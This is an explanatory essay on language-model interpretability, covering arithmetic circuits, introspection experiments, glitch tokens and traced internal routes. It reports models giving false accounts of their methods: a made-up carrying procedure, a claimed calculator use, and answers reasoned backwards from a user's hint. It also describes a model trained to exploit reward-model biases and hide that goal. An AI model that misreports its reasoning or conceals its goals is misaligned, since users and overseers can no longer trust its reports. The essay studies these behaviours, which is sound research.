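The brain does have a code built from several periods, but its known use is to track location. The code is carried by grid cells, which researchers first found in rats, in the entorhinal cortex next to the hippocampus. Each cell fires at many places as the animal moves around, and these places form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. The spacing of the pattern differs between groups of cells.

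Combining several groups of grid cells can identify which repeat of a pattern the animal is in, which is impossible from one group alone. If a rat on a straight track has three groups whose patterns repeat every 30, 40 and 50 centimetres, the combination of all three repeats only every 6 metres. As the rat moves, its position within each pattern shifts, much as adding a number turns every dial in a language model's code. Grid cells therefore show that nerve cells can support a code of this general type.

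Grid cells don't show that people add with a periodic code. Their spacings are unrelated to decimal notation, whereas the language models' main periods come from it. Neurons that respond to 6, 16 and 26 but not to the numbers between might be evidence for such a code in human arithmetic, especially if disturbing those neurons changed the last digits of people's answers. The 2022 recordings of single neurons couldn't have revealed a period of ten even if one existed, because the numbers went up to only 5 and the answers to only 9.

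### Likenesses and differences

| Aspect | People | Language models | Comparison | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size and exact digits | Brain damage can spare one and impair the other | Interventions can disable one and leave the other | Similar division, different parts | Fairly good, but few of the human tests use two-digit sums |
| Memorised small sums | Recall whole answers, such as 15 | Lookup features lead to a last digit | Partly alike | Good for people, disputed for models |
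| Decimal notation | Round numbers make addition faster | Main circles have periods of 2, 5 and 10 | Same influence, different use | Strong |
| Choice of method | Often switch methods between sums | Several pathways contribute to one sum | Different | Strong for people, moderate for models |
| Serial steps | Often work through a two-digit sum in stages | Pathways run in parallel in one forward pass | Different | Strong, unless the model writes out its steps |
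| Working memory | Hold a carry or running total in mind | Attention copies both numbers to where the model calculates | Different | Good for behaviour, weaker for the brain areas involved |
| Learning history | Move from counting to recall, partly through their own answers | Learn by predicting text | Different | Strong |
| Kinds of error | Carrying makes errors more common | GPT-J often misses by ten, with no clear link to carrying | Probably different | Moderate, with no direct test on the same sums |
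| Repeating codes | Known for location | Found in addition | Unknown | Weak, an analogy only |

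## Why does a model describe a method it did not use?

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, then asked how it got 95. The model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same parallel pathways as before.

The reply is partly right, because the model has features for 6 plus 9. But nothing in the traced circuit produces a total of 15 or carries a 1.

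### Two skills learned separately

According to the team, the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many people's accounts of how they add, and imitating those accounts helps it predict the next word. No text shows how to add two numbers in a single forward pass, so training had to produce that ability by adjusting the network until its answers were right.

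When the model writes its explanation, information about how it worked out the sum may still be available, because its attention layers can draw on activations from the position where it did the calculation. But pretraining puts little pressure on the model to use those activations to describe its method.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also found that, during training, models became good at a decision task long before they could report faithfully on how they made the decisions. The faithful reports then emerged quite suddenly. So a model can develop a link between performing a task and explaining how it does so, but learning the task doesn't automatically produce one.

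### Reasoning backwards from the user's answer

The reasoning a model writes before it answers can be part of how it computes the answer, unlike an explanation it gives afterwards. But that reasoning can still misrepresent how the model reached the answer.

In one of three cases that Lindsey and colleagues compared in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the problem involved the square root of 0.64. The model wrote that it had used the square root of 64, and the attribution graph contained that step. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The attribution graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though this method could have missed one.

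In the third problem, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 internally, then wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The true value is about 0.76. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the model changed its written reasoning to arrive at the new number. In the square-root problem, the model gave the correct value whatever the user suggested. A reader would have had trouble telling the real calculation from the invented one by the text alone.

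Larger studies test written reasoning by adding hints to questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints such as an answer the user seemed to favour. In 10,276 cases the hint changed the model's answer. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its such cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. Young also cites an earlier study with rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

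A keyword count suggested that models mentioned the hints in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. Users who read only the answer would miss many of these acknowledgements. The exact rates depend on the classification method, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

These hint tests mostly measure omissions. A model that doesn't mention a hint may describe the rest of its reasoning correctly, but when Claude says it carried a digit, it describes a step that didn't happen.

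### Injecting a thought and asking about it

Conversation alone can't show whether a model has access to its internal states, because the model could be imitating the many descriptions in its training text of people examining their own thoughts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2026) therefore put a known state into the model. To get a pattern for bread, for example, he recorded the model's activations as it was about to respond to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. The prompt explained the procedure but gave no clue to the word.

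At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the word, so it couldn't infer the answer from its own text. The injections also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting an injection of "ocean" but added that the ocean remained calm.

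Lindsey sets four conditions for a model's report on its internal state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred it from its own output. The model must also represent the state as its own, for example as "a thought about love" rather than just an impulse to say "love". His experiments offer only indirect evidence for this last condition.

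Claude's explanation that it adds by carrying fails the accuracy condition. A newer model might describe the parallel pathways correctly because its training data described them, but this wouldn't show that the model had examined its own calculation.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, detects injections. One group of features favours the answer "no" by default. Other features respond to the injection and suppress that group, which allows the model to say "yes". The version of Gemma with only pretraining claimed to detect an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to tell the difference first appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse responses.

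Later training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's denial that it notices anything may therefore be partly a trained habit.

### Noticing that something is odd

Detecting that a concept was injected may require much less self-knowledge than naming the concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of usable trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither named the right concept in more than 14% of trials at any layer. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time.

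Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. Some of the reports of detection are also doubtful, because at one setting where Qwen did well, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that models have access to more information than this. The researchers injected a concept into a model, then removed the injection before asking about it. Under some prompts, the model's responses still carried information about which concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can have lasting effects on a model without the model recognising them.

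Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can tell an injection, which changes their activations, from an odd prompt. In some trials they left the activations alone and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had been able to tell injections from ordinary trials, but they often labelled these prompts as injections. They still couldn't reliably tell the two apart when "textual manipulation" was one of the options. This fits a general sensitivity to anything irregular. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude model from the original study, so its reports may have a better basis.

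In some tests the answer is also very easy to find in the model's activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked it which sentence it was. Early in pretraining, the model's answers were no better than chance (11.1%), but a simple classifier could already identify the sentence from the activations 98.3% of the time. After training, the model was right 89.6% of the time at the same setting. It had learned to report something easily read from its activations, which is much easier than describing how it solved a problem.

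Other apparent successes at self-report don't require access to internal states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses models that seem to know their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. Their reports followed the style of the text they had just written, and a different model could guess the temperature equally well from the same text.

Together, the injection experiments are strong evidence that models have some access to their internal states. But the access they demonstrate is unreliable and mostly concerns artificial disturbances. None of them involved asking a model to describe an ordinary calculation such as 36 + 59.

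Training can improve a model's descriptions of its own computations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to describe what the activations of Llama 3.1 8B represent. On new text, Llama 3.1's descriptions of its own activations scored about 50 out of 100, compared with 21 for Qwen3-8B's descriptions of the same activations. Llama 3 8B, a close relative, did as well as Llama 3.1, so the advantage may come from having internals similar to those being described.

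### People also give reasons that were not their reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know what caused their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases explain their choice using common ideas about why someone would make it. In several of their studies, outside observers guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave.

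In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a related effect they called choice blindness. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many who missed a swap explained why they had preferred the face they were given, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that the face they had actually chosen didn't have.

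Claude Opus 4.1 did something similar in another of Lindsey's experiments. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense, and when asked about it, the model said it was an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. The model seems to have checked its earlier activations, which Lindsey had altered, whereas the people holding the wrong photograph apparently made no equivalent check.

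Claude's account of carrying is closer to the stockings study. Both the shoppers and the model gave an explanation that would suit a typical person, and neither seems to have based it on what actually happened.

The comparison works less well for arithmetic. The children in Siegler's study gave broadly accurate reports of how they had added. People who add in stages have intermediate results to report, whereas Claude produced its sum in a single forward pass.

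Common ideas about human reasoning also come from people, so they will often be right about other people, but a language model that uses them to describe itself is applying them to a different kind of system. The shoppers also believed their explanations, whereas it isn't clear that Claude's reply expressed any belief about its own workings.

### When a model says what it wants

A model could learn to talk about its wants the same way it learned to talk about addition. Human writing is full of statements about motives, and developers train models to describe themselves in particular ways. A model's statement that it wants to help people may come from this training, while something else determines its choices.

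Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) mentions a version of Claude that researchers trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers also penalised it for mentioning those biases. When asked, the model was reluctant to reveal its goal, but researchers could find signs of the goal in its activations. This shows that a model's goal can differ from what the model says about it, but not how often this happens without deliberate training.

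There is also evidence that models can report preferences fairly accurately. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary people. One of them, Macbeth, was buying a flat and cared to differing degrees about features such as ceiling height. The researchers set the weight of each feature at random, so the model couldn't guess it from common sense, and they never stated the weights in the training examples. They then asked the model, in separate conversations, how heavily it weighed each feature.

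The weights the model reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights that best explained its choices, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For GPT-4o without the preference training, the correlation was only 0.10. After further training to report the weights for some of the characters, the preference-trained model reached 0.74 on the others.

So a model's statements about its preferences can be informative, even though a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the model found the weights by introspection. Training on the choices may also have taught it matching descriptions of them. The preferences were also narrow, and the model applied them when acting for someone else and had no reason to conceal them.

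A model's statement about what it wants, including a statement that it wants nothing, is by itself weak evidence of what drives its choices. The evidence is stronger if the statement predicts the model's choices in other conversations, and stronger still if changing the internal state behind those choices also changes the model's statements about them.

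## What do glitch tokens show about how models read?

The odd methods described so far begin after a model has read its prompt, but the reading itself can also be odd. A model starts with only an embedding for each token. If training barely changed that embedding, the model has almost no information about the token, even when a person could easily read its letters. Researchers call these glitch tokens.

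### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were working on a way to generate prompts that make a GPT model produce a chosen word. Their method relied on related tokens having similar embeddings. To see how well this held, they sorted the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each one. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) report that the same few tokens kept appearing, whatever the cluster was about. They included " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The space at the start of the first two is part of the token.)

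When the pair asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". An older GPT-3 model gave stranger replies to similar requests. It once replied "You are a banana", and it also insulted the user. Sometimes it claimed that it couldn't hear or spelled out an unrelated word letter by letter.

Rumbelow and Watkins then tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and found 374 that caused problems. In 241 cases the model was merely confused, as when it repeated "bsite" as "website", presumably because "bsite" rarely occurs alone. They classed the other 133 as truly weird.

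In a follow-up experiment, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*) gave GPT-J three examples of a string followed by its copy, then a new string to copy. The model copied all 100 ordinary words and all 100 nonsense strings, but only 17 of 85 glitch tokens, so unfamiliar strings were not a problem in themselves. Software splits a nonsense string into short, familiar tokens, which the model can copy one by one.

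A model can read the same letters correctly or incorrectly depending on how the software splits them into tokens. Commenters on *SolidGoldMagikarp II* found that ChatGPT misread "rawdownload" when it came directly after a quotation mark, because it was then a single token. When a space came before it, it became two common tokens, " raw" and "download", and ChatGPT repeated it correctly.

The prompts may partly explain why some of the replies sounded sinister. Another commenter told GPT-3 that a list of glitch tokens was a coded language, invented by something to express its internal state and objectives. GPT-3 translated it as the boast of a powerful being that could spread its code across the universe. The commenter then sent the same prompt without the list, and GPT-3 still described a sentient being striving to fulfil its purpose.

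### How a token misses its training

Developers usually build a model's vocabulary before they train the model. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes. A program finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a collection of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this thousands of times. Any frequent enough string gets its own token, even if it isn't a word.

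Several of the strangest tokens are the usernames of people in a Reddit forum for counting upwards, one number per comment. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* traces " davidjl" to a member with 163,477 posts there. Others, such as "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", look like code from online shops. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI built the vocabulary from raw web text but trained the models on more carefully selected text, which may have left out many of these sources.

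A token can also get almost no training even when the text containing it stays in the training data. The program that built the vocabulary had to create " TheNitrome" before it could create " TheNitromeFan". Once the longer token exists, the tokenizer uses it wherever the full name appears, so the shorter one almost never occurs. The blogger Lao Mein, who traced nearly all the known glitch tokens to a source, describes such leftover tokens in *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*.

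In many models, a token's embedding changes only when that token appears in the training text. If it never appears, the embedding keeps its random starting values, although some training methods use weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's numbers and can pull the unused embedding towards zero.

In GPT-J, tokens lie at an average distance of 1.00 from the centre of all the model's embeddings, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies at 0.063 and " TheNitromeFan" at 0.064. These two are therefore at most 0.13 apart, so the model receives nearly the same numbers for both. Its later layers process those numbers without having been trained to handle them. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) cites work showing that glitch tokens also disturb attention patterns and activations in the middle layers.

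The model also learns not to write these tokens. At each step, training lowers the scores of the tokens that did not come next, so a token that never comes next has its score lowered every time. A model can therefore fail to repeat a glitch token both because it has no useful information about the input and because it has learned to avoid the token it would need for the output. It could still write the string using smaller tokens, but only if it had learned which letters the glitch token contains.

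GPT-2 uses the same list of numbers to read a token and to write it, so training on the output side also moves the embeddings of unused tokens. In the small version of GPT-2, many glitch tokens lie near the centre, as in GPT-J, but in GPT-2 XL they tend to lie unusually far from it, so distance from the centre is an unreliable way to find them. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that different starting values might explain the difference between the two versions.

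### Searching a whole vocabulary

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a more dependable search. For models with separate lists for reading and writing, they measure the size of each token's input embedding x:

size(x) = √(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + …)

An unusually small embedding suggests that the token had little training. For models with a shared list, they first average the embeddings of tokens that they know to be unused, such as spare placeholders. They call this average u and measure how far each token's direction differs from it:

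distance = 1 − (x · u) ÷ (size(x) × size(u))

Here x · u means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The distance is 0 if x points in the same direction as u and 1 if they are at right angles. Unused tokens share a direction because training on the output side pushes them all the same way.

These measures only identify tokens that may be under-trained. Land and Bartolo then test the top-ranked 2% with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. They confirm a token as under-trained if the model always gives it a probability below 1%. In OLMo, a model with public training data, both measures closely tracked how often each token had appeared in training. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo confirmed 191 as under-trained, and testing only the top 2% confirmed 175.

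| Model | Origin of tokenizer | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J | Reused from GPT-2 | 50,400 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built on the model's own training data | 50,277 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Reused from GPT-NeoX | 50,280 | 178 |
| Llama 3 8B | Extended from an OpenAI tokenizer | 128,256 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Extended from an OpenAI tokenizer | 151,646 | 2,450 |

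The first four models support the explanation based on mismatched text. OLMo has nearly the same vocabulary as GPT-NeoX but was trained on different data, and it has many more under-trained tokens. GPT-J likewise has about three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed under-trained token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

In the models they tested, Land and Bartolo typically found that 0.1–1% of the tokens in the vocabulary were severely under-trained. A single document can be enough to create such tokens. In StarCoder2, a model for writing code, several come from one file of word game solutions that included words in Swiss German dialects.

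### Glitch tokens in 2025 and 2026

ChatGPT stopped misreading the original tokens on about 14 February 2023, apparently because OpenAI had patched it. New tokenizers have since removed many old glitch tokens and introduced others. Land and Bartolo found that GPT-4o had trouble with tokens that seem to come from Chinese advertisements. OpenAI's open models from 2025 use an extended version of GPT-4o's tokenizer, according to the *gpt-oss* model card. In *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, the blogger fi-le counted about 936 tokens with very small embeddings in these models. A commenter on the post pointed out that a small embedding alone doesn't prove that a token had too little training.

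*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader test, which counts a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. It reports much higher rates in ten open models, from 11.9% of the vocabulary in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% in the older Mistral 7B. By this standard, Llama 3.1 8B has 22,026 glitch tokens, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 in its close relative Llama 3 8B. The newer figures include many tokens that a model may have seen often but cannot spell, so they don't show that the problem has grown.

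One example is "fortawesome". A model asked about "fort awesome", with a space, correctly described a library of icons. When asked about the string without the space, which is a single token, the model described a game about building forts.

Removing such tokens from the vocabulary can break normal ones. Qwen3.8-27B has a glitch token "rastructure", which its tokenizer needs to build "Infrastructure". When Tang and colleagues deleted the rules that create glitch tokens, they repaired 41% of the glitch tokens in this model, but 6.5% of its normal tokens stopped working properly. Because there are many more normal tokens than glitch tokens, the total number of glitches rose.

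Their alternative keeps the vocabulary unchanged. A program searches in advance for ordinary tokens that spell the same string as the glitch token, tests which combination the model handles best, and substitutes it whenever the glitch token appears. This repaired an average of 85% of glitch tokens without harming normal ones. In five of the models, average accuracy on questions, copying and code completion involving glitch tokens rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. Other repair methods change the embeddings or later activations. Land and Bartolo recommend preventing the problem by building the tokenizer on text that resembles the training data and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run.

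There is much less evidence about the strongest commercial models. Tang and colleagues cite reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but the GPT-6 report is a forum bug report about endless repetition. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* describes a prompt made of common words, "see the below" followed by a dash. Claude seems to have read the prompt as an unfinished user message and continued it. That can happen without an under-trained token.

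### Letters hidden inside tokens

Language models don't directly see the letters in even well-trained tokens. For years, they were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the model receives the word as one or more chunks, never as a row of letters. Models also split words differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in one model and nine in another.

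*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on letter-level tasks. Without written reasoning, the models correctly counted the characters in 97.7% of English words that fit in one token, but in only 46.2% of words that took six or more. With written reasoning, accuracy was 100% for one-token words and 75% for words of six or more tokens. Words with more tokens are usually longer, so length probably explains part of the decline.

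A fairer comparison is between English words and random strings of the same length. Tokens average 3.17 characters in English words but only 1.89 in random strings, so each token in a random string hides fewer letters from the model. Larni and colleagues found 25 clear differences in performance between the two kinds of text, and 23 favored the random strings, which people have no obvious reason to find easier than real words.

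Still, several of the models were almost perfect at saying whether a word contained a given letter, so they must have learned a good deal in training about how their tokens are spelled. Similarly, a person who hears "strawberry" doesn't hear its letters but may remember them.

Tokens also don't explain every mistake, since a model may have a word's letters available and still miscount them. *CharBench* (2025) found that errors in counting a letter depended more on how many times it appeared in the word than on how the tokenizer split the word.

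*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025, leading models could answer the strawberry question but still got it wrong after small changes, such as adding an extra r to the word. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained some models on that exact question. Larni and colleagues' tests from October 2026 show that letter-level tasks remain difficult for open models of up to 32 billion parameters. When asked to extract the text between two given character positions in a long document, the best model succeeded only 6.75% of the time. These results don't cover the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

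### Is a glitch token just a gap in training?

A sceptic could say that we can't learn anything about how models think from glitch tokens, because they are just inputs that training missed. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) also attributes them to tokens appearing too rarely in the training text. If so, a model that answers "distribute" is processing numbers that carry almost no information about the string, rather than following a strange but competent method of reading. More training on that token would probably fix the error.

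The objection is right that the strange replies are poor evidence of any particular algorithm. The experiments with different tokens for the same letters are more informative. Models have trouble with "rawdownload" and "fortawesome" as single tokens, but they can handle the same letters split into smaller tokens. This means they have the skills to process the strings but lack useful information about the single tokens that represent them.

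A person who knows the alphabet but has never seen "SolidGoldMagikarp" can still copy it, spell it, pick out "solid" and "gold", and notice that the whole is odd. Even an unfamiliar Chinese character has strokes that a reader can copy. A token's embedding has no such visible parts, so any information it carries about spelling had to come from training.

The same is true of numbers. A single token for 226 doesn't show that the number ends in 6, so a model has to learn what 226 shares with 36 and 96, for example by representing numbers as points on circles. Glitch tokens are tokens for which a model hasn't learned such properties.

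This difference between models and people comes from the tokenizer, which is a design choice. Land and Bartolo note that some models read raw bytes without a tokenizer, but are usually slower to run. Developers have not widely adopted these models.

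## Which internal routes look familiar to people?

Some routes that researchers have traced are more familiar than adding with cosines. Someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas would probably think of Texas first, then Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses Texas as an intermediate step, and it answered "Sacramento" when Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California at that step. They also found that the model chooses some rhymes in advance and uses many of the same features in different languages.

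### Recalling one fact through another

The two halves of the Dallas question can fail separately. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave an answer that wasn't a capital. They could also replace Texas with places that are not US states, but this took a stronger signal, perhaps because those places fit less naturally into the circuit.

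The Dallas features also connect directly to the Austin features, and both this shortcut and the two-step route contribute to the answer. The shortcut isn't clearly less human, since a person who knows Texas well may also link the two cities directly.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes similar experiments on newer Claude models. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated the pattern of activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to write that word later. They gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

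In another experiment, researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China" while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. The model therefore seems to use one representation of the country for all four questions.

These word patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the most active ones throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. They compare the patterns to the global workspace, which in one neuroscience theory is a small pool of information that many specialised brain processes share and that a person can report and reason with. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global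 Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper on these experiments, notes that the comparison is limited because the brain's workspace depends on signals that travel back and forth, while a forward pass runs in one direction.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic reported that its researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead. They had expected it to improvise until the last word and then choose one that rhymed and made sense.

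Lindsey and colleagues found that the model planned its rhyme in advance. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the rabbit features there, the model ended the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit". Changing the planned word at other positions had no effect.

The planned word also affected the words before it. The rabbit features helped activate features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". With the rabbit features suppressed, the model chose a different transition that suited "habit".

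The team then injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, a poem about moonlight ended with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One published example for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare", so the injected features may carry some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or the substitute network may have missed some plans. The team did not compare the model with people writing verse, but a person could use and describe the method of choosing a rhyme and then writing a line that leads to it.

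### One concept in several languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the language and selected the right word.

Of the 27 features in the shared parts of these circuits, 20 were active in all three languages. Only ten were influential enough to remain in all three simplified graphs, so the circuits are similar but not identical.

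The team could change each part of the calculation separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used, although the synonym features had to be six times as active as normal. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

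In a broader test with translated paragraphs, the model shared far more features across languages in its middle layers than near the beginning and end. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of features that a smaller model did. English still has a special role because the shared features for largeness connect more directly to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

A person who speaks French and English doesn't have to learn twice that large is the opposite of small. A model that uses the same features for both languages looks familiar in this respect. But sharing features also needs fewer parameters, so training could favour it even in a system that otherwise works very differently from a person.

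Anthropic found that a newer model can also use its knowledge of a language without going through the word patterns. Researchers showed it a Spanish passage and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. People can likewise speak grammatically without thinking about grammar.

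### Knowing when a line is full

Source code, court rulings and old emails often have a fixed line width. A person writing by hand can see how much room is left on a line, but a language model receives only tokens. To break lines in the right places, it has to estimate how many characters it has used, compare that with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit. For example, a ten-character word won't fit on a 50-character line that already has 42 characters.

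In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

Ten features track the position in the line. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and usually two are active at once. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, nerve cells that fire when an animal is in a particular place. The ranges widen further along the line, just as animals perceive larger numbers less precisely. Unlike grid cells or a model's circle of ten, these features don't become active again at regular intervals.

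The ten features are also parts of a single smooth shape. When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. On a straight line, the counts would either be too close together to tell apart or need a huge range of values. Giving each count its own dimension would use far too many dimensions. The curve avoids both problems by bending through a few dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts distinct.

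The model represents the line width on a similar curve. To compare the count with the width, some attention heads in effect rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads respond strongly near the end of the line. Each responds most at a different distance from the end, and together they give a good estimate of the space left. Gurnee and colleagues compare the resulting features to boundary cells, which fire when an animal is a certain distance from a wall.

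Finally, the model has to compare the space left with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers replaced the activations for one count with the average activations for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve shifted where the model broke the line.

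The model gets its count in a less familiar way. Attention heads in the first layer estimate how many tokens have appeared since the last line break and multiply by an average length of about four characters. They then adjust for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. No single head gives an accurate count, but the model adds several rough estimates together.

A person could follow the overall plan, and some of the features resemble nerve cells in animals, but people don't check how much space is left on a card by rotating curves. It is unclear how common such curves are. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for them in three open models on tasks such as tracking indentation and the depth of nested brackets. They found similar curves, with features like place cells, only when the model could compute the quantity from nearby tokens. Other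 tasks produced more complicated or incoherent representations.

### Are the published cases typical?

Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "undoubtedly a biased sample". They come from the roughly one quarter of prompts that gave satisfying insight, and even for those prompts the team explained only a small fraction of what the model did. Each graph also relies on corrections that nobody can interpret.

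The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they can miss part of the mechanism even in the successful cases. In the circuit for the opposite of "small", the features for opposites seem to work partly by changing where attention heads attend, which the graph cannot show. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Longer tasks may therefore involve routes that nobody has tried to trace.

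The way researchers label features could make models look more human than they are. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it and looking for what they have in common. If the texts have nothing in common that a person would recognise, the feature may get no label or a misleading one. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeats the line-breaking study in open models, found that automatic labels often missed the features' role in counting.

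Gurnee and colleagues had a similar problem. They made little progress when they first searched for quantities they thought the model might use, and later realised that the model doesn't represent those quantities cleanly. They found the right ones only after looking at the features in an attribution graph.

The search that found the word patterns in the newer Claude models is even more selective. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers. Because it looks for things the model could put into words, it will tend to find the parts of the model's processing that most resemble verbal thought.

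Selection can also favor unfamiliar routes, because strange results attract attention. Addition became a well-known example because the model doesn't use the school method. We therefore can't infer from the published cases what share of a model's routes are human-like.

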